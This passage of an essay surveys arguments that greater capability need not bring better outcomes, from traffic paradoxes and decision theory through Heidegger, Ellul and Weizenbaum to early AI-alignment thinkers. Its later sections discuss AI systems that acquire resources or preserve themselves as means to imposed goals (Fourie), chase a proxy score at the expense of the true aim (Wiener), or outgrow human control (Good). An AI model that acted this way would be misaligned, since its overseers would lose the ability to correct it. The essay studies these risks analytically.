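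1. There are two routes. Each has a long, wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. The first route begins with its narrow road, and the second ends with its narrow road.
2. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.
3. The city builds a link that takes no time to cross and joins the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. The first driver to use it takes about 40 minutes, so others follow.
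4. Eventually all 4,000 use both narrow roads, and everyone takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to either old route would take 85, so nobody does.

Each driver has gained an option, uses it sensibly, and arrives 15 minutes later than before. The harm arises because many people choose separately. A single dispatcher directing all the cars could leave the link empty, so the theorem about extra options would hold for her. She could do slightly better by sending 500 drivers across it, which would bring the average down to about 64.7 minutes, though the other 3,500 would then take 67.5.

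*On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) translates the original paper into English, and its figures show that the effect depends on how busy the roads are. With six units of traffic, the link raises everyone's journey from 83 to 92. With two units it cuts the journey from 61 to 52, and with twenty nobody uses it. Braess also saw that knowledge plays a part, because drivers who know the travel times move to the quicker path and spoil the better arrangement. Tittel cites a real example, the closure of 42nd Street in New York for Earth Day in 1990, when traffic seemed to flow better than usual. This is weak evidence, since it is an impression from a single day and people may have stayed at home because they expected jams.

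News can have a similar effect in a market. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical traders who own corn and can trade claims to next year's corn. Some claims pay out only if the year is good, and others only if it is bad. In his example, a trader who doesn't know what kind of year is coming has an expected utility of 9.54. If he alone can find out, it rises to 10.21, because he can sell the claims he knows to be worthless, or to 10.88 if he speculates with everything he has. But if everyone finds out together, prices adjust at once, nobody gains from trading, and expected utility is 9.54 again.

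Private knowledge may not improve what people produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each trader can invest one unit of corn to get either 25 units in a good year or 24 units in a bad year. A claim to one unit in a good year sells for 0.3, and a claim to one unit in a bad year sells for 0.5, so investing for a good year is worth 7.5 and investing for a bad year is worth 12. A trader who secretly knows that a good year is coming still does best to invest for a bad year, as long as he sells the resulting claims before others find out.

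Public news can do harm if it comes too early, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose one farmer works on a hill and another in a valley. In a wet year the hill farm harvests 49 tonnes and the valley farm 1, and in a dry year the figures are reversed. Both kinds of year are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the tonnes she ends up with, so each extra tonne matters less than the one before. If they agree in advance to split the total equally, each is sure of 25 tonnes and a utility of 5. But if a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who is about to do well will refuse. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of a utility of 7 or 1, an average of 4.

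Each farmer would give up as much as 9 tonnes to suppress the forecast, since the square root of the remaining 16 is 4. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, after which the news does no damage.

He allowed an exception when people can use the forecast to produce more. If the forecast lets the unlucky farmer switch crops and harvest 4 tonnes instead of 1, the average utility is 4.5, and she would still prefer the insurance. If she can harvest 16, the average is 5.5, and the forecast is worth having.

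### Winning by giving up options

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling collected cases in which people gain by giving up options or making them worse. In one, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to anyone else, so the seller could accept any price between the two. If they settle on $18,000, the buyer gains $2,000. But suppose he first makes a binding public bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him at least $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so she has to accept about $16,000, and the buyer gains about $4,000 instead of $2,000.

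In another of Schelling's cases, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears she will go to the police. She would gladly promise not to, but he has no reason to believe her. Her freedom to testify later could therefore get her killed. Schelling suggested that she might save herself by confessing to something the kidnapper could blackmail her with.

Appearing sensible can also be a handicap. Schelling imagined a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him ten dollars. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calmer man would have more trouble making the same threat believable, because the householder would expect him not to carry it out.

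Skill at bargaining can still be useful in these cases, since the house buyer needed some ingenuity to think of the bet. The ability to bind oneself is also a valuable option. An option hurts the person who has it when other people know about it and expect that person to use it. If the seller had also bound herself in advance to accept nothing below $19,000, there would be no sale, and the two would lose the $4,000 they could have shared.

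### Ulysses and the ropes

Odysseus faces a similar problem with his own later choices. Suppose that before his ship reaches the Sirens, he values hearing the song and surviving at 10, sailing past with wax in his ears at 4, and drowning at −100. He knows the song will change what he wants, and that he will steer for the rocks if he is free to move. If his crew ties him to the mast, he can't steer, and he gets 10. If he were good enough at untying knots to escape the ropes, his best plan would be the wax, at 4. The extra skill would leave him 6 worse off by the values he holds when he makes the plan.

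The ropes make Ulysses worse off by the values he has during the song, when he wants only to reach the Sirens. Whether more capability is better for him therefore depends on which of his preferences count. Similarly, a smoker who wants to quit may ask a friend to hide her cigarettes, and being clever at finding them doesn't help her.

The economist Robert Strotz addressed the problem in a 1955 paper on people whose plans change over time. He described two remedies. A person can bind himself in advance, or accept that he will change his mind and choose the best plan he will actually follow.

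### Agents who would rather not know

The failures described so far come from costs, mistakes, other people or changed preferences. Later philosophers found that free information can look bad even to a careful agent acting alone, if she doesn't follow expected utility theory. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, one of the alternatives Pettigrew discusses, lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version of her rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

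Suppose an agent who follows this rule can take a bet that wins 3 or loses 10, or decline it and get 0. She will soon hear a free tip. Half the time the tip is good, and the bet then has a 90 per cent chance of winning. The rest of the time the tip is bad, and the chance is 50 per cent.

- With no tip, the chance of winning is 70 per cent. The bet scores −10 + 0.49 × 13 = −3.63, so she declines and gets 0.
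- After a good tip, it scores −10 + 0.81 × 13 = 0.53, so she takes it. After a bad tip she declines.
- Beforehand, her plan to listen and then bet only on a good tip has a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, a 50 per cent chance of 0 and a 45 per cent chance of winning 3. It scores −10 + 0.9025 × 10 + 0.2025 × 3, or about −0.37.

She prefers not to hear the tip because she would act on it in a way that now looks too risky to her. An agent who maximised expected utility would listen, since the plan yields 0.85 on average.

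Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, examine agents whose beliefs are too vague to represent with a single probability. Suppose such an agent can pay 4 for a ticket that returns 10 if a fair coin has landed heads. The ticket has an expected gain of ½ × 10 − 4 = 1, so she wants it. She also has no idea whether a sealed box contains a red card, so her credence that it does covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

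Before she buys, someone offers to tell her whether "the coin landed heads" and "the card is red" have the same truth value. If they do, the coin landed heads exactly when the card is red, so her credence in heads also ranges from 0 to 1. If they don't, it landed heads exactly when the card isn't red, and her credence has the same range. Either way, the ticket's expected gain now ranges from −4 to 6. If she judges bets by their lowest expected gain, she will refuse the ticket and miss the expected gain of 1, so she would pay a little not to be told.

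Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible current decision rules. They find a conflict here, since it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence but reasonable to have imprecise beliefs. As *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* makes clear, the analysis relies on a disputed view of how these agents should make a series of choices. A defender of expected utility can say that avoiding free evidence is so odd that it counts against any theory that allows it. Someone who finds caution or vague beliefs reasonable can answer that the theorem only ever applied to one kind of agent.

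### The part of the premise that is a theorem

Decision theory proves that greater capability is better by the agent's own goals if the agent maximises expected utility and meets the four conditions. The proof covers only the expected result, calculated from the agent's own credences, so the actual result can still be worse. It extends to a group only if the group chooses as one agent with one set of utilities, so it applies to the traffic dispatcher but not to 4,000 drivers choosing separately.

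The claim about everyone affected also requires assuming that when better information or a new option changes what an agent does, the change is good, at least on average, by the true measure. The axioms of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage do not imply this.

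## Philosophers of technology on means that change ends, 1954–2026

Since the 1950s, several philosophers of technology have argued that new means change what people want. Good's theorem assumes instead that an agent's preferences stay the same while its means improve. People usually assume the same about tools, thinking of a technology as a neutral instrument for pursuing goals they already have. On this view, a better instrument is an improvement for anyone whose goals are good.

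If these philosophers are right, the assumption that greater capability yields better outcomes can fail even where Horkheimer's worry about bad rulers doesn't apply. A society of well-meaning people could start with good ends and lose some of them by getting better at pursuing the others.

The neutral view is common outside philosophy. *On Guns and other Devices* illustrates it with the American National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's remark that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, points out that the view also comforts inventors because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for what users do.

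### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Few philosophers defend the neutrality thesis explicitly. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, reject it, but they consider Joseph Pitt's defence the best one. Heyndels summarises the argument of Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, as follows:

1. An artefact can embody a moral value only if people can identify that value empirically from the artefact.
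2. People cannot identify moral values in this way.
3. Therefore artefacts cannot embody moral values.

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses and the poor people who rode them. Historians dispute the story. Even if it is true, inspecting the bridges would reveal only their height and materials. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action, so the bridges themselves can't have values because they can't endorse anything.

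Heyndels replies that this definition confuses a value, such as fairness, with people's endorsement of it. He also rejects the second premise, because a purely physical description of an artefact leaves out the purpose someone made it for. For example, a city bench may have spikes that stop homeless people from lying down. Anyone can learn what the spikes are for by asking the designers or watching who stops using the bench, and this also shows what the bench is designed against.

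One spiked bench is enough to refute the thesis that artefacts can never embody moral values. But it doesn't refute the weaker claim that most tools suit many purposes, so that good people usually benefit from better tools. The premise depends only on this weaker claim.

The philosopher David Morrow argued in 2014 that a technology can do harm on balance even when none of its users has bad preferences. Suppose twenty crews fish a lake, and all of them want the stock to last. If sonar lets a crew that breaks the catch limit gain many extra fish instead of a few, more crews will break the limit and the stock will collapse. Morrow adds that a device can tempt people into short-sighted choices because they give too little weight to the future. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess the two sides of the continuing dispute.

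### Heidegger and the power plant on the Rhine

The fishing crews never stop caring about the lake. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger feared a deeper change, in which people could see a lake only as a supply of fish. He published this argument in 1954, in an essay translated as *The Question Concerning Technology*.

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, accepts that technology is a means to an end. He calls this instrumental definition "uncannily correct", since it fits a jet aircraft as well as a weather vane. But he thinks it leaves out what is distinctive about modern technology, and that people who regard technology as neutral understand it least. His argument runs roughly like this:

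1. To understand what a means is, we have to ask what it is to bring something about. A silver chalice depends on the silver, on its shape, on the ritual it is for and on the silversmith. (These are Aristotle's four causes.)
2. The Greeks understood making as letting something appear that was not there before. Heidegger calls this revealing, and he thinks every technology involves some way of revealing things.
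3. Modern technology reveals things as supplies that people can extract, store and send wherever someone wants them. Heidegger calls such things standing-reserve, meaning stock on call.
4. People then come to see everything as stock, including one another. Heidegger calls this way of revealing Enframing.

Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river much as it was. The plant dams the river so that its pressure turns turbines, which supply electricity to a network. Heidegger says that the river has become a supplier of water power, and that the power station now determines what the river is. He grants that the Rhine is perhaps still a river in a landscape, but only as something the vacation industry sends tour groups to see.

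Heidegger thinks the same has happened to people. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but he now works to supply cellulose for paper, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger takes the phrase "human resources" as further evidence. In *The Turning* (1962), he goes further and writes that technology only seems to be a means in human hands.

An engineer who doubles the output of a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine has done well by any standard that treats the river as a source of power. But if she has come to see the river only that way, she no longer has a standard by which the change could be a loss. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) similarly describes someone who can see a forest only as wood and not as sacred. If everyone saw the Rhine only as a source of power, its beauty would still be part of the true objective, but no one would mention it when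 the engineers set their targets.

Heidegger offers little evidence that this happens, and his contrast between old and new technology is weaker than he suggests. He says a windmill differs from a power plant because it doesn't store energy. But medieval millers dammed streams to store water until they needed it, and peasants must have seen their fields partly as a supply of food. People still campaign to remove dams for the sake of rivers, so Enframing hasn't replaced other ways of seeing. He could plausibly make the more modest claim that people who handle something as a quantity all day may stop noticing its other qualities.

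Heidegger denied that technology is demonic or that its course is an unalterable fate. He thought that pushing on with it blindly and rebelling against it were equally futile. This position gives engineers little idea of what to build instead.

### Ellul on efficiency

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul also published his main work on the subject in 1954, and it appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. Technique therefore includes accounting, advertising, police work and athletic training as well as machines.

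Ellul argued that efficiency becomes the only criterion because measurement seems to settle the choice. Once people know that one method does the same job as another at half the cost, picking it feels no more like a choice than agreeing that four is greater than three. Managers have to justify choosing a slower method because it is more beautiful, but not choosing a faster one. Competition adds pressure, because firms that keep the slower method may go out of business.

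Each method also creates a need for the next. One of Ellul's examples is the English textile industry:

1. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work so fast that spinners couldn't supply enough yarn.
2. Inventors responded with the spinning jenny, which produced more yarn than the weavers could use.
3. Edmund Cartwright then built a power loom to use it up.

Each inventor in this sequence solved a problem left by the previous invention, and none of them had to want an industrial society. In Ellul's more sinister example, the police have to watch everyone to be sure of catching every criminal, even if every officer is kind and every law is just. He concluded that technique now develops by its own logic and that moral judgement from outside hardly affects it. The sociologist Robert Merton, in his foreword to the English edition, described a civilisation committed to "continually improved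 means to carelessly examined ends".

The police example is a good argument against the premise, since the harm comes from pursuing a decent aim more thoroughly. But Ellul's general claim has a gap, because a method can be called efficient only after someone has decided which gains and losses to count. The battery cage is a very efficient way to produce eggs if the hen's suffering is not counted. The European Union banned the conventional cage from 2012. Farmers still looked for the cheapest method, but a moral judgement had changed which methods they could consider.

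### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, brought this tradition into computing with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence the user typed for keywords and applied stored rules to turn the sentence into a reply. If the user mentioned her mother, the program might ask to hear more about her family, though it contained no information about what a mother is.

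Weizenbaum was disturbed by how people reacted to ELIZA. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some people believed ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. According to Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship*, a magazine review of the book, specialists in psychiatry were considering such programs as replacements for human therapists. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* draws a parallel with the release of ChatGPT's voice mode, when OpenAI's head of safety described having an emotional, personal conversation with it. ChatGPT is far more capable than ELIZA, but the secretary's reaction suggests that people will confide in a program with little capability.

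Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement. A program can rank possible prison sentences by how likely each is to prevent another crime. A judge also has to consider mercy, remorse and what the victim is owed, which can't be measured in a common unit and added up. The AI researcher John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and his answer was "nothing". In his book, Weizenbaum attacked McCarthy for even asking the question, which he thought was obscene.

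In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quotes his own book to show that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world through different experiences from a human being's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. He therefore thought people should not give computers certain tasks, however capable computers became.

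Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) lists the projects that Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce, including tools that would substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" and work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. The main example was machine psychotherapy. Weizenbaum compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that a culture that accepted such treatment would have a poorer idea of what a human being is.

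Weizenbaum took the phrase "instrumental reason" from Horkheimer. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, retells his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't feel able to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead, which replaced the question of whether to attack people with the question of how to do it.

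Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, condensed the book into a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore experience that no language can describe. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

Both premises need qualification. Buchanan points out that a voting system rightly treats people as anonymous, and Weizenbaum himself accepted that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance while operating. Human therapists don't fully understand their patients either, and some patients have no therapist. So even if computers never fully understand people, they could still be better than the available alternative.

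Buchanan preferred to make programs less dangerous by having them show their reasoning, and to rely on managers who understand a program well enough to overrule it. He contrasted this approach with Weizenbaum's and cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's advice to give people and computers the work that suits each.

### McCarthy's review

McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, published a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. In a draft from March, McCarthy (1976) says that Weizenbaum uses computer science to support the claim, made by Ellul and others, that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong. He also complains that Weizenbaum makes extreme statements and later contradicts them. Sarasin (2022), who reread the book more than forty years after its first German edition, also found it sweeping and contradictory.

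The two men exchanged replies that April. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) argues that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are to blame, not rationality. He reasons the same way about lobotomy: if the operation destroys essential parts of a patient's personality, it doesn't cure her, so there is no need to say that the cure did too much harm.

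On this view, a bad measure of success should be replaced with a better one. The landmine case is harder for McCarthy, because the scientists could have got all their facts right and still asked the wrong question. He could count a badly chosen question as another wrong assumption. The dispute would then be about whether getting used to calculating makes people more likely to ask the wrong question, and neither man offered evidence on that.

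McCarthy has the better argument on psychotherapy. He considered work on a computer therapist premature, but asked why it would be immoral if researchers took the usual medical precautions to test whether it worked and what side effects it had. Heinz and colleagues reported such a trial in 2025, with 210 adults and a chatbot called Therabot. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen further among its users than among people on a waiting list. Researchers can test Weizenbaum's fear for individual patients, but this trial couldn't show whether widespread use would change how a culture thinks about people, which was his larger fear.

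McCarthy also rejected the claim that a computer's different experience makes its mind alien. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This argument is weaker than it looks, since deaf-blind people still have human bodies, needs and upbringings.

McCarthy worried mainly about who would get to forbid research. If people call a project obscene, others will ask how to prevent it, and he wanted to know how a poor graduate student could be sure of staying innocent. Weizenbaum had also asked why the case for stopping genetic research needed explaining at all. Buchanan made a similar objection to McCarthy's, replying that the public can't make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons. Weizenbaum answered that people need no experts to tell them what is right. That may be so, but they still need some way to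 settle disagreements, which a list of forbidden projects without reasons doesn't provide.

### Feenberg on redesign

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied under Marcuse, compared these positions in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), classifying theories of technology as instrumental, substantive or critical.

| Theory | Does technology carry values? | What can people do about it? |
|---|---|---|
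| Instrumental (Pitt) | No | Choose good uses for it |
| Substantive (Heidegger, Ellul) | Yes, above all control and efficiency | Limit it, or change their attitude to it |
| Critical (Feenberg) | Yes, those of the people who shape its design | Redesign it |

Feenberg objects that instrumental and substantive theories both treat technology as something people can only take or leave. Pitt, Heidegger and Ellul all accept the device as it is. Pitt asks what to use it for, while Heidegger and Ellul ask how people can avoid being ruled by it. None of them gives much thought to whether engineers could have built it differently. Weizenbaum does not fit neatly into the table, because he shared many of Ellul's fears but believed that people could choose. He usually recommended refusal, so Feenberg's objection applies to much of his book too.

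Feenberg's examples show people changing existing technologies. In the early 1980s the French telephone authority gave households a small terminal, the Minitel, for looking up information. Users began sending messages to strangers with it, and the network's operators adapted to them. In the United States, exploding steamboat boilers killed or injured thousands of people before Congress imposed strict safety rules in 1852. Engineers still looked for efficient boilers, but only among designs that met the rules. Eventually people came to see safety as part of what a boiler was rather than as an extra cost.

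Costa and Andrade support Value Sensitive Design, in which engineers consider moral values while they build an artefact instead of leaving them to the user. Feenberg's approach explains the boilers and the hen cages better than Ellul's. Its weakness is that redesign requires power, and a technology may give more power to the people who benefit from the existing design. Redesign is also less likely if a device has already changed what people would ask for.

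### Whether new means alter what people want

Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-think a Bad Slogan* argues that having a gun can affect its owner's habits, emotions and values, and so incline him to act in certain ways, though it doesn't compel him to kill. This is plausible moral psychology, but the argument needs data. There is better evidence that other technologies can change people's values. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied Indian villages as cable television arrived, and reported in 2009 that women there became less accepting of domestic violence and less likely to prefer sons to daughters.

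So new means can change people's attitudes, and the change can be for the better. The television study doesn't show that final goals changed, because some of the women may always have wanted respect and only learned that other women received it. Most new wants are wants for means, as when someone who buys a car begins to want petrol. Heidegger's claim is about final goals, so it needs evidence that people have stopped valuing something for its own sake, which is much harder to collect.

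If final goals do change, whether the new means are an improvement depends on which of a person's preferences count, as it did for Ulysses. A man who buys a phone to keep in touch with friends may come to prefer scrolling to seeing them, and unlike Ulysses, he probably had no warning that his preferences would change.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, applies a related argument to AI in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She compares today's systems to mirrors because developers train them on records of what people have said and done, and the systems reflect the patterns in those records. She draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people must keep making themselves by choosing what to become. Vallor argues that if people leave such choices to systems trained on the past, old patterns will persist and people will get less practice in the judgement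 needed to change them.

Suppose a company trains a program on twenty years of its own hiring decisions. The program will favour applicants who resemble the existing staff, and managers who rely on it will become worse at recognising anyone else. This mechanism is more specific than Heidegger's, and a researcher could test it by comparing managers who use the program with those who don't. The mirror comparison fits less well for systems that developers also reward for solving new problems. The Navier–Stokes proof that Gamburd discusses, for instance, was not in the record of past mathematics. Vallor, like Feenberg, wants people to build these systems differently rather than give them up.

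### Whether measurable aims displace the rest

Weizenbaum compared some research to the joke about a drunkard who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Ellul's account of efficiency suggests how the same thing happens in an organisation. When a committee compares two plans, a plan with a figure attached is easier to defend than one with only a description.

Winner's 1980 essay also discusses the mechanical tomato harvester, a case that is better documented than the bridges. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine in the late 1940s. It was too rough for the existing fruit, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty varieties, and the improved means of harvesting thereby changed what growers counted as a good tomato. Harvesting costs fell, and the number of tomato growers in California dropped from about 4,000 in the early 1960s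 to about 600 in 1973.

The growers sold by weight, so better flavour mostly earned them no extra money, even though a panel of tasters can score tomatoes quite reliably. Measurement can also help a neglected aim. A family living beside a factory can complain about smoke more easily once a monitor shows how much there is. Measurable aims therefore seem to displace others mainly when someone rewards the measurement and nobody with influence defends what it leaves out.

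### Whether available power creates pressure to use it

Ellul quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Weizenbaum predicted more specifically that governments would use speech recognition, which the Defense Department was funding in the 1970s, to listen to telephone calls. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the country, and he thought only technical limits had kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency was converting recorded speech into searchable text.

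His prediction was good, but Soustelle's "necessary" is too strong. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many states that could build one have chosen not to. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. The pressure to use a new power comes from identifiable sources, such as rivals who may use it first or investors who want their money back, and it varies with the strength of those sources.

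*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains part of this pressure without supposing that technique has a logic of its own. It first distinguishes natural things from artefacts. An oak grows by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping only because someone made it for that. Once the maker has imposed this end, the bed has to be stable and roughly flat. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. For example, if there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams.

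Fourie applies the idea to AI systems. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then use it where resources are limited, acquiring resources may become necessary to the end they imposed, even though nobody asked for it. Conflicts are also likely because the developers' training objective, the company's aims and the user's request may differ. Other unwanted behaviour will come from accidents, as when Aristotle's man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

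This improves on Ellul by explaining how an end that people chose with good intentions can bring unwelcome means with it. Fourie concludes that people should manage such tendencies as features of complex artefacts rather than try to eliminate them as bugs. That seems too strong, because whether a means is necessary depends on the end, the time horizon and the surroundings, and people can change all of these. Fourie himself suggests shortening the planning horizon to make resource acquisition and self-preservation less necessary, which is redesign in Feenberg's sense. Some ends can also be reached by other means, as when a builder who can't get bricks uses wood. How often an end requires a system to acquire more than its developers gave it is an empirical question, and Fourie acknowledges that the evidence on such goals is still limited.

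## The claim that intelligence and goals are independent, 1960–2026

Ellul and Weizenbaum wrote about people who acquire better tools and lose sight of their goals. A machine that searches for means by itself also needs a goal, and someone has to supply it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought people could easily supply the wrong one.

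Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Even though nothing in it has broken down, the factory may bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a 1949 draft, rejected by an editor at *The New York Times*, in which Wiener wrote that machines will do what people ask of them, not what people ought to ask.

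Wiener thought speed made the problem much worse. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but no sense of where his limbs are, so he can't stand up. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but learn too late that he needs it. If people can't step in once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

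His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to train it on a war game because they couldn't use real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. The game score is the agent's objective U, the country's survival is part of the true objective W, and a better player is more dangerous wherever the two conflict.

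Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and completely obedient. He compared it to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs. He ended by directly attacking a version of the premise, the "naive assumption" that the faster people put their new powers to use, the better.

In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Hong (2004) treats Wiener's essay as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Much of the public argument was about whether automation would free workers from drudgery or put them out of work, but Wiener's point about purposes would apply in either case.

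### Samuel's refutation

Wiener's article relied partly on IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel published a refutation of the article in *Science* that September. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

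This is a good answer to someone who fears that machines will rebel, but the bottle factory ruins its owner by following instructions, all of which he gave it. Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's argument, since a machine that derives new aims from the ones it was given may derive some that the programmer never thought of and would have forbidden.

Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worry about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He preferred the earlier paper, which he dated to 1952 and which described the dangers of machines as an embodiment of human stupidity. Both men therefore blamed human stupidity for the dangers, but they disagreed about whether it was cause for alarm. Samuel's main evidence was that computers had by then done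 a great deal of good, which is fair evidence about the computers of 1981, since they could do little without an operator.

### Good's proviso

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, expected machines to pass human intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that he expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and that it would end in either Utopia or human extermination. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

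Good (1966) returned to the subject in a better-known paper, written in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

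Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage usually drop the proviso, though Connolly, Althaus and Skipper keep it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The proviso makes the benefit depend on docility, which isn't part of Good's definition of ultraintelligence. Dropping it leaves the premise in its most optimistic form. The proviso is also awkward in practice, because the machine would already have to be docile enough to answer honestly before people could learn from it how to keep it docile.

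Good's optimism is easy to miss. According to Gizmodo, writers tend to omit the opening sentence of his paper, in which he claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He evidently thought that going without one was more dangerous than building it.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about superintelligence as a teenager, quoted his own definition of smartness in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). The definition covered what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend, which is much broader than skill at finding means to an end. If a smarter mind comprehends more of everything, it seems natural to expect it to comprehend more about right and wrong.

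In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was to "become or create our successors". In *Re: purpose of AIs*, a message from about the same time, he argued that an AI much smarter than people would be a better judge than they are. He admitted that nobody could know what it would do, but thought the result would probably be better than leaving humans in charge until they blew themselves up. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped it would turn out to include endless growth for every human being.

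His argument for building superintelligence quickly went roughly like this:

1. Either some goals really have value or no goal does.
2. If some goals have value, a superintelligence will discover which ones and pursue them.
3. If no goal has value, it doesn't matter what a superintelligence does.
4. So nobody can lose anything of value by building one.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected to the first step because a goal can have value to one agent and not to others. Suppose a mother wants her child to live, and this goal has no objective value. She would still lose a great deal if a superintelligence turned the child into computer parts. Fabulich's objection therefore also defeats the third step.

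Yudkowsky himself eventually gave up the second step, and he described his mistake in a series of essays in September 2008. *That Tiny Note of Discord* explains that he had believed any superintelligence would do what was right, and had defended this with an argument he was proud to call formal. He traces the flaw to an unexamined assumption that what is right is the same as what every possible mind would find compelling. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he admits that he had been treating morality as a mystery. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how his "folly broke" when he grasped the general idea of an optimization process, though he was no longer sure of the year. Such a process is anything that steers events towards some target. Natural selection is one, and it produced eyes and parasites regardless of whether either was good.

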